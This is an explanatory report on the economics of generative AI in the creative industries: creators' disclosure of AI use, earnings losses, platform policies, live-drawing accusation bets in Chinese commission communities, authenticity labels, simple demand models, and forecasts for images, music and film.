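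Some creators use AI while expecting it to replace them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing work. One designer said AI could make a logo in 15 minutes that used to take three to five days. He gains from that speed only until his customers expect it. If the price of a logo falls from $50 to $5, he needs ten times as many orders to earn the same.

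### Using AI openly

The best evidence on how disclosing AI use affects funding comes from Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that haven't been made yet. In August 2023 it began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that involved AI with other projects before and after the change. They estimate that the policy reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. At those averages, a project that would have raised $10,000 from 200 people would raise about $6,000 from 152, so the average pledge would also be smaller.

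Kickstarter hosts gadgets as well as art, so the loss for an illustrator could be larger or smaller. Projects lost more when AI did more of the work and when the disclosure was very enthusiastic, and they lost less when the disclosure was detailed and seemed sincere. In follow-up experiments, people thought a creator who relied heavily on AI was less competent. A game designer would therefore probably do better to write "I painted all 60 cards and used AI for the box background" than to say she is thrilled to be using AI.

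Openly AI-made work also sells poorly on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models. Fortune (2026) reports that one in six uploads was AI-generated, but that these models made up only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. Those figures imply that they sold for about 42% of the average price of other models. Their share of sales is low partly because new uploads of any kind compete with a catalogue of more than two million models.

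Some websites don't let creators earn money from AI-generated work. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Medium, Pixiv and Reddit prohibit users from making money from it, while DeviantArt requires a label on AI works for sale. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) notes that Pixiv's membership service, Fanbox, banned AI work completely, so even a popular AI illustrator could not sell memberships there.

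### Using AI quietly

Many freelancers don't mention AI unless a client asks. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* that this was the most common approach to disclosure among the freelancers they studied, 79% of whom used AI. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI use, and some took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less confident that they could spot it and preferred to be told in advance.

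The study covered many kinds of freelance work. Because 81% of clients encouraged at least some use of AI, much of this silence is probably due to misunderstanding rather than deceit. Freelancers and clients also disagreed about which uses were minor. An illustrator might consider it minor to ask a chatbot for ten logo ideas, while her client believes he is paying for the ideas.

Creators who don't disclose their use of AI may lose more trust if someone else reveals it. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* cites research in which exposure by another party damaged trust more than voluntary disclosure did. Creators may also underestimate how much their audience cares. For *Do Musicians Have an "AI Optimism" Blind Spot?*, English (2026) surveyed 127 music creators and 419 fans. Only 14% of creators who often used AI thought fans cared a lot about human authorship, compared with 67%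 of those who didn't use it. Among the fans, 81% said AI music wasn't authentic.

English suggests that creators who already rely on AI tools persuade themselves that fans don't mind because they use the tools. But creators who think fans don't mind may also be more willing to start using AI, and they may be right about their own fans. English recruited participants partly through his podcast about singer-songwriters, and its listeners probably care more than most people about who wrote a song.

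### Earnings and lost commissions

Many artists say they have already lost work or income to AI. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 54% said it had reduced their income. Publishers Weekly reports that 37% of illustrators in Britain's Society of Authors said AI had lowered their earnings and 26% had seen commissions cancelled or redirected. Musicians in Moises' survey were far more positive. Of those who earned money from music, 26% said AI had raised their income and fewer than 4% said AI had lowered it.

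These answers are weak evidence of AI's effect, because artists rarely learn why a commission never came. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), the British photographers who reported those losses also reported a 10% rise in income. Artists' earnings were also falling long before image generators existed. The research centre CREATe found that British visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500.

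Studies that compare work more and less exposed to AI don't rely on artists' own explanations. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research in which image generators reduced freelance job posts for image creation by 17% and freelancers in artistic occupations lost work and earnings. Even highly rated freelancers were affected, though *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that their losses were not always statistically significant.

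Christos Makridis studied American artists more broadly and found no clear fall in pay in the occupations more exposed to AI, as he explains in an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International. The effect on employment was uncertain, while working hours changed more clearly. His measure of exposure is based on language models, so it may miss much of the effect of image generators. His results and those for online freelancers can also both be true. Online freelancers sell many small, separate jobs that a customer can easily give to a generator, whereas an employed designer also meets clients and fixes other people's files. Average pay can also hold steady if the lowest-paid artists leave the occupation.

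The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reports that in Britain and the United States the median full-time illustrator is earning more than before, while the median part-timer is earning less. Small jobs may be disappearing first, which would hurt beginners most, though some illustrators may have gone part time because they had already lost work.

### Posting less, or posting elsewhere

Some artists respond by withdrawing their work from public view. Two Chinese art platforms took opposite positions on AI in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on 22 February, and Lofter launched an AI tool for making profile pictures on 6 March. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang, examines what creators did afterwards.

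They compared creators with people who had joined a few months earlier, at the same point in their time on the platform. People tend to post less the longer they have been on a site, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed that decline with the effects of the policies. For example, they compared someone in her eleventh month when Lofter launched its tool with earlier members in their own eleventh month, before the tool existed. The table uses their estimates to calculate the changes caused by each policy.

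| Month after the policy | Lofter: share of creators posting | Lofter: works posted | Graffiti Kingdom: share of creators posting | Graffiti Kingdom: works posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | -2.8 points | -23% | +1.6 points | +19% |
| Second | -6.5 points | -45% | +1.4 points | +13% |
| Third | -6.6 points | -44% | +0.9 points | -7% |

The fall on Lofter was large, while the rise on Graffiti Kingdom was small, and the last two changes in works posted there could be due to chance.

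Fu and colleagues argue that creators were responding to what they inferred from each policy about the platform's future, including its commitment to human artists and how much AI competition they would face. The timing on Lofter supports this. After protests, the company removed the tool within two days, yet creators posted even less in the second month than in the first, although the tool was no longer competing with them. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* says such choices signal to people "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued".

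The creators who cut back most were popular, disliked AI or also posted on other platforms. Those who posted elsewhere could leave Lofter without giving up an audience, so some of the missing pictures probably appeared on other sites. The public dispute may also have driven people away by itself. On Graffiti Kingdom, the effect of the signal is harder to separate from the direct effect of the ban, since removing AI pictures leaves more attention for human ones.

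Artists may also hide their work to keep it out of training data. When DeviantArt introduced an image generator in November 2022, it included users' art in the training data by default. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works relative to craft artists. The photographers in PetaPixel's report had 46% fewer pictures publicly visible on their websites, which their association attributes mainly to fear of scraping. Hiding pictures does little harm if regular clients already know the photographer, but new clients need to see the work before they can hire.

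Other artists stay and change what they make, as some Pixiv illustrators did by moving slightly away from subjects popular with AI users.

### Drawing live to answer an accusation

In the Chinese communities where people commission anime-style characters, customers want a person to draw their idea and often discuss it with the artist as she works. Some now settle suspicions of secret AI use with an "AI duidu", a bet in which the accused artist draws live. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part. A typical bet has four stages:

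1. Someone publicly accuses an artist, often because of details such as a necklace chain that stops in mid-air, and either side proposes a bet.
2. They agree on rules and choose an intermediary to hold the money. Each side commonly stakes two to three times the price of the commission.
3. The artist draws on a livestream, often for about two hours. The accuser usually sets a subject similar to the disputed picture and may reveal it only at the start, so that the artist can't prepare an AI image.
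4. Recognised artists and experienced customers compare the two pictures and vote on whether AI made the first one. The intermediary then pays the winner.

In one case, each side staked 800 yuan and 252 of 287 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

The livestream can show that an artist is able to draw the disputed picture, but not that she drew it. Suppose that 60 of 100 accused artists used AI and 20 of them draw well enough to pass, while 10 of the 40 honest artists fail because they are nervous. The voters would condemn 50 artists, including 10 who were innocent, and clear 50, including 20 who had used AI. The real error rates are unknown. Accusers won most of the completed bets, but nobody could check the verdicts, and only three of the people interviewed had been accused.

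Even when honest artists win, they lose time and endure stress. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. In another case, toilet breaks were limited to five minutes. Some artists avoided ordinary corrections because redrawing a line might look suspicious. Refusing to take part can look like guilt. One artist learned only after losing that finishing the picture by hand wasn't enough to win. Another interviewee described an intermediary who ran off with the money.

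Artists who lose these bets may be blacklisted and miss out on commissions. The community has few ways to restore the reputations of people it falsely accuses. One accused artist reported online harassment to the police, who opened a case. Most participants still thought the bets were worthwhile, mainly because they deter people from secretly using AI.

False accusations are also a problem elsewhere. Reddit's r/Art forum banned the artist Ben Moran in December 2022 over a picture that looked AI-generated. Artnet News reported that a moderator said reversing the ban would let trolls "dictate the state of the community". One artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey now records most of their work in case they are accused. But some of the people Shen and colleagues interviewed no longer trusted recordings, because AI can fake those too. Suspicion can also discourage artists from experimenting,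 since voters treat a sudden change of style as a sign of AI use.

### Certificates and personal contact

A certificate could spare artists from having to prove their work is human-made each time someone accuses them of using AI, but buyers need to know what it means. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes Authortegrity, a planned scheme in which software would analyse a book and a person would then check the result. A book would count as human-authored if people had created at least 50% of the content, which is probably much less than most readers would expect. Some musicians use a "Human-First" label, but Interspace Music's *Human-First Label Gains Ground, But Lacks Verifiable Standard* points out that nobody can check it against an agreed definition.

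In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but experiments with real payments have often found no measurable premium. There seems to be no public sales data showing that buyers recognise these certificates or pay more because of them.

A certificate would also favour established authors even if it worked. If it costs $60 per book and an author earns $3 a copy, she needs 20 extra sales to cover it. That is a 0.2% increase for an author who normally sells 10,000 copies and a 50% increase for a beginner who normally sells 40.

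Selling in person gives customers a different kind of proof that a person made the work, because they meet the maker. The Daily Cartoonist reports that prints, conventions and private commissions still provide good income for many illustrators. An artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey said many conventions ban AI art from their artists' areas. An illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI had "just brought me more customers". In English's survey, fans who spent at least $500 a year on live music tended to find new artists through concerts, trusted curators and word of mouth.

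### What can work for a beginner

Established creators can usually offer more proof that their work is their own, and with less effort. They have years of sketches and finished work from before image generators existed, and followers who may believe them if someone accuses them of using AI. Memberships suit them because people already want to support them, and they can take some of their audience along if they leave a platform. Their main risk is using AI secretly, because they could lose the trust these advantages depend on if their audience finds out.

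Novices have fewer followers to lose, but strangers may judge them more harshly. Hwang and colleagues cite research in which people penalised novices more than established professionals for work that seemed AI-generated. Novices are also easily accused of using AI because they have little earlier work to show and their style may still be changing. Taking their work offline would protect it from scraping, but it would also keep them unknown.

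Openly selling fully AI-generated pictures is a poor way for beginners to start, since anyone can generate similar ones. Using AI for work outside their main skill is more promising. A novelist could generate a short trailer and explain that she wrote every word of the book, or a singer could use AI to clean up a home recording. The filmmaker Zack London attracted a large YouTube audience with openly AI-made videos, but the many people who tried the same thing and failed are much harder to count.

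The most affordable ways for a beginner to prove that her work is human-made are to keep her drafts, record some of her process and sell to people she can talk to. A new illustrator could offer small portraits at a local convention, where customers can watch her draw, though she would have to pay for a table. Nobody has yet followed a group of beginners to find out whether these methods earn them more than using AI would.

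## How demand is likely to change

A beginner deciding how to sell her art has to guess what buyers will want in five or ten years, when AI work will probably be better and cheaper. Nobody can survey those buyers yet, but a simple model of a single purchase shows which changes would make people switch between human and AI work, and how large those changes would have to be.

### A model of one purchase

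Suppose someone wants a picture for her wall and is choosing between a human-made one and an AI one. She buys the human one if:

h > (pH − pA) + (qA − qH)

Here h is her human premium in dollars, and pH and pA are the prices of the human and AI pictures. The terms qH and qA are what each picture would be worth to her if she didn't know who made it. The right-hand side is the extra money she pays for the human picture plus any enjoyment she gives up by choosing it.

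In an invented market of 100 buyers, 40 have a human premium of $0, 35 have a premium of $2, and 25 have a premium of $10. At first, both pictures look equally good to every buyer.

| Situation | Cost of choosing human work | Buyers who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Human picture $8, AI picture $5 | $3 | 25 |
| AI price falls to $1 | $7 | 25 |
| AI price is $1 and the AI picture is worth $4 more | $11 | 0 |

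The large price cut alone changes nobody's choice, because the 25 buyers who would pay up to $10 extra for human work still only have to pay $7 extra. They switch only when the AI picture also becomes much better.

The buyers might also doubt that a person made the picture. If they think there is only a 40% chance that one did, their premium falls from $10 to $4. That covers a $3 price gap but not a $7 one, so all 25 would switch if AI pictures cost $1. To keep them at that price, the artist would have to make them more than 70% sure, compared with 30% when AI pictures cost $5. Proof of authorship therefore matters more as AI pictures get cheaper.

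The average premium can be a misleading guide to how many buyers will choose AI. In this market it is $3.20, more than the original $3 price gap, yet 75 of the 100 buyers choose AI. A small average can also hide a minority who would pay more for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated an average premium of 0.8 cents for human-designed games, which is what they would find if 95 buyers in 100 didn't care and the other five would each pay 16 cents more.

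Without labels, buyers may also think the AI picture is human-made. The premium then depends on the difference between the two beliefs:

effective premium = h × (belief that the human work is human − belief that the AI work is human)

In the games experiment, buyers who saw no labels thought the AI games were about as likely as the human ones to have a human designer. Even someone willing to pay $10 more for human work would then have no reason to pay extra for it. She might even pay the extra $10 for AI work, since Chen and colleagues found that people tend to think a human made the pictures they love.

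The model describes people who will buy either an AI picture or a human-made one. It leaves out people who would have bought nothing without AI, such as the blogger who needed a picture of a beekeeper in a wheelchair. Sales of AI work to these people can grow without taking any sales from artists.

### When the listener pays the same for everything

Streaming subscribers usually hear whatever the service plays next and rarely compare two songs, so its recommendations influence what they hear much as prices influence what people buy in a shop. They pay nothing extra to play a human-made song instead of an AI-generated one, so when they do choose between two equally good songs, even a slight preference for human-made music should be enough to decide it.

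Streaming services have a financial reason to favor AI music. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) quotes a technology company that sees an opportunity for services to save on copyright costs by filling playlists with royalty-free AI tracks. The saving could be large. Suppose a service charges each subscriber $10 a month, passes $7 of that to musicians and keeps $3. If its own AI tracks make up a fifth of all plays and it keeps their share of the royalties, it earns $4.40 per subscriber instead of $3.

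| | Subscribers | Kept per subscriber | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only other people's music | 1,000 | $3.00 | $3,000 |
| One fifth its own AI tracks | 1,000 | $4.40 | $4,400 |
| The same, after 300 people cancel | 700 | $4.40 | $3,080 |

The service could lose 30% of its subscribers and still be better off. Listeners who mildly dislike AI music are unlikely to cancel in such numbers, so they have little power to stop the service from replacing record companies' songs with AI music. Record companies have more power because they could refuse to license their catalogues to it. Deezer, by contrast, keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. How much people listen to AI music will therefore depend heavily on what a few companies decide to recommend.

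### Quality, cost and oversupply

Buyers are most likely to move towards AI work if its quality improves, because a large enough quality advantage outweighs any fixed premium for human work. AI has already matched or beaten human work in some blind tests of pictures, poems and small games, though not in feature films. People can improve too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, designers who had watched an AI design a game made games that buyers rated as more creative and polished, but buyers still offered less for them than for the AI's games.

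The quality of AI art may also depend partly on human artists. Goldberg and Lam warn that if AI drives human artists out of the market, they will produce less original work for future models to learn from. This would matter less if developers found other ways to improve their models.

Lower production costs have a limited effect on buyers, since the price of a $5 picture can fall by at most $5. Many AI pictures and songs already cost almost nothing, so much of this change has already happened. Cinemas usually charge the same for a film that was cheap to make as for an expensive one, so most of the saving goes to the producer. Cheaper production leads to more films, but it doesn't give audiences a reason to choose them.

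Human artists can also use AI to lower their prices. Suppose the artist in the invented market uses AI for the backgrounds and cuts her price from $8 to $6.50, while AI pictures stay at $5. Her work now costs $1.50 more than an AI picture, so the 35 buyers with a $2 premium join her existing 25 customers. But if using AI halves everyone's premium, those 35 will pay only $1 extra and won't buy her work. She keeps her 25 customers, but each pays $1.50 less. AI assistance helps her only if her price falls by more than her customers' premium does.

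Oversupply can make good work harder to find. Goldberg and Lam's theoretical model accounts for the effort of searching. A wider choice encourages people to look, but too many poor or similar works can make them give up, and sales could then fall even as the number of works rises. If a customer spends five seconds on each picture, she needs about 50 seconds to find one she likes when one in ten suits her, but more than four minutes when only one in 50 does.

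On the marketplace studied, sales grew after AI images arrived, so congestion from the number of images had not outweighed the benefits. If congestion gets worse, customers may go straight to an artist they already know or generate a picture themselves. Oversupply could help established artists while making new ones harder to find.

### Familiarity, age and ethical objections

Dislike of AI in entertainment has so far grown while the use of AI has spread, at least in surveys that repeat the same questions. If people dislike AI art mainly because it is new, the premium they place on human-made art should instead shrink as they get used to AI art. Perhaps familiarity takes longer to reduce dislike, or perhaps seeing more bad AI pictures makes people more hostile.

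Sales of AI work can rise even if dislike of it grows. Suppose a buyer would pay $2 extra for human-made work today and $3 extra in five years, while the quality advantage of AI work grows from nothing to an amount she values at $5. If prices are equal, she would choose human work today and AI work in five years, even though she would care more about human authorship by then.

Demand could change as younger people replace older ones, but only slowly. Luminate found that 13-to-17-year-olds were the only age group with a net positive view of AI-assisted work in every medium. Suppose one adult in 60 dies each year and is replaced by someone turning 18, and net interest is 60 points higher among the new adults than among those who died. Average net interest would then rise by about one point a year. In the United States, net interest in AI music fell seven points in six months of 2025, so people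 changing their minds can easily outweigh the effect of generational replacement.

Today's teenagers may also change their minds. People aged 18 to 24 are far more negative, and if that is because they are looking for work, the teenagers may become equally negative when they start looking. Luminate could test this by checking in 2031, when the current 13- to 17-year-olds will be 18 to 22. The difference between the age groups is probably due to generation if they are still positive then, and to stage of life if they have turned negative.

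Labels help human artists only where buyers are already willing to pay more for human-made work. In the invented market, nobody would pay $3 more for the human picture if both pictures seemed equally likely to be human-made. With trusted labels, the 25 buyers who care most would return to the human picture, and the other 75 would still buy AI. Labels would have no effect if nobody would pay extra for human work, and the games experiment found no sign that naming a human designer raised what people paid.

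Objections about jobs and copyright could change in opposite directions. In Deezer's 2025 survey, reported by Wendel, 73% thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material to generate music without the original artist's clear approval, and 69% thought AI songs should earn lower payouts than human ones. Licensing deals that artists agree to could ease the copyright objection and reduce the part of the human premium that comes from it. But if musicians and illustrators lose more work, people may worry more about jobs and become more willing to pay for human work. There is not enough evidence to say which effect will be larger.

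### Whether acceptance follows quality

Some people expect resistance to fade as AI improves, as it did with earlier technologies such as recorded sound in cinemas. Many American cinemas employed musicians to accompany silent films, but after *The Jazz Singer* came out in 1927, cinema owners installed sound equipment and dismissed them. The American Federation of Musicians spent more than $500,000 on advertisements against "canned music", some showing a robot musician. Audiences kept coming, and cinema orchestras had almost disappeared within a few years.

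The musicians' campaign resembles today's objections to AI, but the choice facing audiences was different. Sound films also let people hear the actors speak, a large gain in quality. Hardly any cinemas offered the same film with a live orchestra, so customers who preferred live music couldn't express that preference by buying a different ticket. The recordings also still came from human musicians. Audiences' acceptance of the loss of live performance in cinemas therefore doesn't show that they would accept music made without musicians.

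Computer animation also overcame early suspicion. Steven Lisberger, who directed *Tron* (1982), later said that the Academy had refused to consider the film's effects for an Oscar because using computers seemed like cheating. *Toy Story*, the first fully computer-animated feature, became the highest-grossing film of 1995 in the United States. About a decade later, the largest American studios had mostly stopped making hand-drawn features.

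But people still wrote *Toy Story*, designed its characters and decided how they moved, and Tom Hanks voiced Woody. Pixar's software was also not trained on other artists' films without permission. So Pixar's films are a closer precedent for AI-assisted work than for fully AI-generated work.

Comparisons with past technologies can also easily leave out the ones that failed. In the 1980s several companies used computers to add colour to old black-and-white films, and many directors objected. In 1988 the US Congress created a national film registry and required coloured versions of the films in it to carry a notice. The fashion soon faded. Colouring software is now much better, yet most people who watch *Casablanca* still see it in black and white. In this case, better technology didn't change what audiences wanted, perhaps because they could already watch the original for the same price.

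These cases suggest that audiences will accept AI tools when the tools give them something new and people remain responsible for the work. But none of the cases closely resembles a song or film made with almost no human contribution.

### Whether human work becomes the scarce good

In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), the economist Alex Imas predicts almost the opposite. He argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money on things they value partly because a person provides them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he calls these things the relational sector. It includes art and live performance as well as teaching, nursing, therapy and restaurants.

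Imas starts from the way people's spending changes as they get richer. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were farmers, and now fewer than 2% are. Machines made food cheap, and people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between industries and changing prices about a quarter. If AI makes people richer, their spending should shift again, towards whatever richer people want more of.

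Imas thinks people will want more human work, because part of the appeal of owning something is that other people want it and can't have it. That desire has no obvious limit, since people can always find someone to compare themselves with. He and Kristóf Madarász found in experiments that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some participants, chosen at random, wouldn't be able to get it.

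Imas and Graelin Mandel later applied this idea to AI in an experiment where people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21%. If both prints were worth $20 when there were many copies, the only copy would be worth $28.80 if a person had made it and $24.20 if AI had, a human premium of $4.60 from exclusivity alone. They suggest that people see AI work as easy to reproduce, whatever the stated number of copies.

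This is promising for painters who sell originals and musicians who sell concert tickets, but much less so for musicians who depend on streaming.

Rising incomes may not bring human artists more customers either. Suppose everyone's income doubles and every premium in the invented market triples, so that 35 buyers have a premium of $6 and 25 have one of $30. At the old prices of $8 for human work and $5 for AI pictures, all 60 would choose human work. But the artist could also earn twice as much in another job, so she might raise her price to $16. If AI pictures still cost $5, her work costs $11 more, and only the 25 buyers with the $30 premium would choose it. Their total spending on her work would double, in line with their incomes.

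The economist Philip Trammell objects that people are hundreds of times richer than they were in the Dark Ages but still spend almost none of their income on human performers. In every period, rich people have spent more on performers than poor people have. But inventors have kept creating other things to buy, such as cars, phones and video games, and people have spent the extra money on those instead. AI could speed up the creation of new things to buy.

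Imas replies that the relational sector is far broader than art. Its main categories already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also argues that traditional craftsmen declined because most households were so poor that they preferred cheap machine-made shirts, and that demand for human work may return once people can easily afford the basics. These arguments support his claim about the whole economy better than they support optimism about artists' jobs. People could spend their extra income on private tutors and restaurant meals, and Imas would be right even if most illustrators had lost their jobs.

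His argument also depends on incomes rising for many people. He says that it applies best to rich countries and that labour's share of the economy may still fall. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, a few artists may find very wealthy patrons while other artists' customers have less to spend.

### Whether the market splits in two

Each prediction could be right about a different part of the market. AI could supply cheap functional work while people supply expensive personal work. This can happen even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose one human artist offers her pictures to the 100 invented buyers, and each picture costs her $6 in time and materials. She can match the AI price and sell to all 100, charge almost $2 above it and sell to 60, or charge almost $10 above it and sell to 25.

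| AI price | Profit from 100 buyers | Profit from 60 buyers | Profit from 25 buyers | Her best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $600 | $480 | $400 | about $12 |
| $5 | -$100 | $60 | $225 | about $15 |
| $1 | -$500 | -$180 | $125 | about $11 |

When the AI price falls from $12 to $5, a human artist does best by raising her own price and keeping only the buyers who care most about human-made work. Even at the higher price, she loses three quarters of her customers and more than half of her profit. If AI becomes cheaper still, she has to lower her price. Competition from other human artists would push it lower.

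Some recent evidence fits this pattern. Getty's sales to large companies grew in 2026, while its cheaper shop, iStock, struggled. In music, PMP Strategy forecast that by 2028 AI-generated music would account for about 60% of revenue from music libraries, which supply background tracks to businesses, but only about 20% of revenue from ordinary streaming services.

However, personal work doesn't have to be human or expensive. The father's song about his daughter's hamster is very personal, and AI made it for almost nothing. Human work can also be cheap, because a famous singer can record a song once and spread the cost over millions of listeners. A split is therefore more likely for portraits, commissions and live events than for recordings.

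### How earlier forecasts are doing

In the best-known forecast, the PMP Strategy study estimated that AI could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or about €4 billion a year. News reports and companies often round this to "nearly 25%". The estimate covers only the royalties that collecting societies gather for songwriters and composers, so it leaves out concert fees and most of what performers earn.

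The consultants divided the market into parts such as streaming, television and background music, then estimated how much AI would take from each. They based these estimates on interviews with about 50 industry professionals and workshops with experts, not on experiments or sales data. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned the study and uses it to argue that AI companies should pay creators.

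The study also gave figures for earlier years, so it is possible to check its progress.

| PMP Strategy's forecast | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI music earns about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 | About 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025, up to 70% of them fraudulent |
| AI music earns about 20% of streaming revenue in 2028 | 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams in June 2026, including fraud |
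| AI music tools earn about €0.6 billion in 2025 | Suno alone reported annual revenue of about $200 million in November 2025 |

If Deezer is typical, the forecast for streaming in 2025 was about ten times too high. Deezer's policy on recommendations lowers AI music's share of its streams, but Apple Music's figure was similarly low. The forecast for 2028 could still come true. AI music's share of Deezer's streams at least doubled in seven months, though it would need to grow nearly sevenfold from 3% to match the forecast. The forecast for AI music tools looks more accurate, since one company was already earning nearly a third of the predicted total.

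Music streaming accounts for only about €0.9 billion of the predicted €4 billion loss, so low streaming figures don't refute the prediction. Much of the rest would come from television, radio, social media and background music in shops. In these markets, a producer or shop owner who wants to save money often chooses the music, and the audience may hardly notice it. No public figures show how much AI music these businesses use.

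PMP Strategy compared creators' income in 2028 with what they would earn that year without AI, but people also misread the estimate as a prediction that income will fall by a quarter from its current level. If €4 billion is 24% of revenue, creators would collect about €17 billion without AI and about €13 billion with it. They collected €12.59 billion in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. If the forecast is right, they will collect about as much in 2028 as they did in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

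Music collections in 2028 will be a rough test of PMP Strategy's forecast. If they keep growing by 7.2% a year, they will reach about €16.6 billion, almost exactly the level PMP Strategy expected without AI. If they stall at around €13 billion, that will support the forecast, although a recession could also cause this.

Royalties and recorded music revenue have kept growing so far. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that royalty collections for all kinds of creative work rose by about 11% in CISAC's latest figures, partly because of an unusual boost from the MLC, an American licensing body. Worldwide recorded music revenue reached $31.7 billion in 2025, its eleventh year of growth in a row, according to Electron Libre's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). A small loss to AI would probably not show up in these totals, since new subscribers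 and higher prices could more than make up for it.

An earlier study by the consultancy Goldmedia, published by the German collecting society GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM, estimated that 27% of creators' revenue was at risk. The two estimates are close, but they don't strongly confirm each other, because GEMA and SACEM are members of CISAC.

### What to expect for images

Businesses will probably use more AI images but buy fewer of them from stock sites, because they can generate their own. Photographers will probably keep customers who need a record of a real event, such as a wedding. Painters and illustrators are likely to do best when they sell originals or work directly with clients. These predictions assume that generators stay cheap and that readers don't avoid companies that use AI images.

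An experiment could show that assumption to be wrong. If a magazine put labelled AI pictures in a randomly chosen half of its copies, and the readers who received them cancelled more often, business demand for AI images should weaken. Another sign would be human pictures regaining a larger share of sales for several years on stock sites with reliable labels. The prediction about personal work would be wrong if private commissions and print sales fell as quickly as stock photography sales, which would suggest that buyers who deal directly with artists don't care much about human authorship either.

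### What to expect for music

AI-generated music will probably spread fastest as background music in videos, shops and mood playlists. Fully AI-generated songs' share of listening on streaming services should grow from its current low level but stay well below 20% in 2028, as long as the major services don't promote them. AI is less of a threat to concerts and well-known singers because their fans want to hear a particular person.

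This forecast would be too cautious if AI songs passed 10% of non-fraudulent plays by the end of 2028 on a service that clearly labels them. It would be too favourable to AI if listeners skipped labelled AI songs far more often than comparable human songs that the service recommended equally often. It would need revising at once if a large service began filling playlists with its own AI tracks. Falling concert sales would be evidence about AI only if fans were spending the money or time on AI music instead.

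### What to expect for film

AI-assisted films and series will probably become normal, with AI used mainly for effects, crowds and backgrounds. Fully AI-generated work should do better in short formats than in cinemas. In 2024 an audiovisual institution told the consultancy PMP Strategy that a high-quality two-hour film was "beyond reach", while a short animated one was already feasible. PMP Strategy expected AI video to earn €48 billion in 2028, about €30 billion of it on social media. Since then, AI short dramas have found a huge audience in China, while the country's first AI feature film sold very few tickets.

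If several AI features by directors without a following earned as much as similar animated films, that would mean audiences are more open to AI films than this forecast assumes. A success for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* in January 2027 would prove little by itself.

Researchers could use the EU's disclosure rules to test the prediction about AI-assisted films. A film with a de-aged actor now needs a notice in the EU but not in the United States. If such films regularly did worse in the EU than their American results would suggest, and similar films without AI did not, the notice would probably be putting viewers off. Studios would then have a reason to use less AI, or at least to avoid using it on actors' faces.
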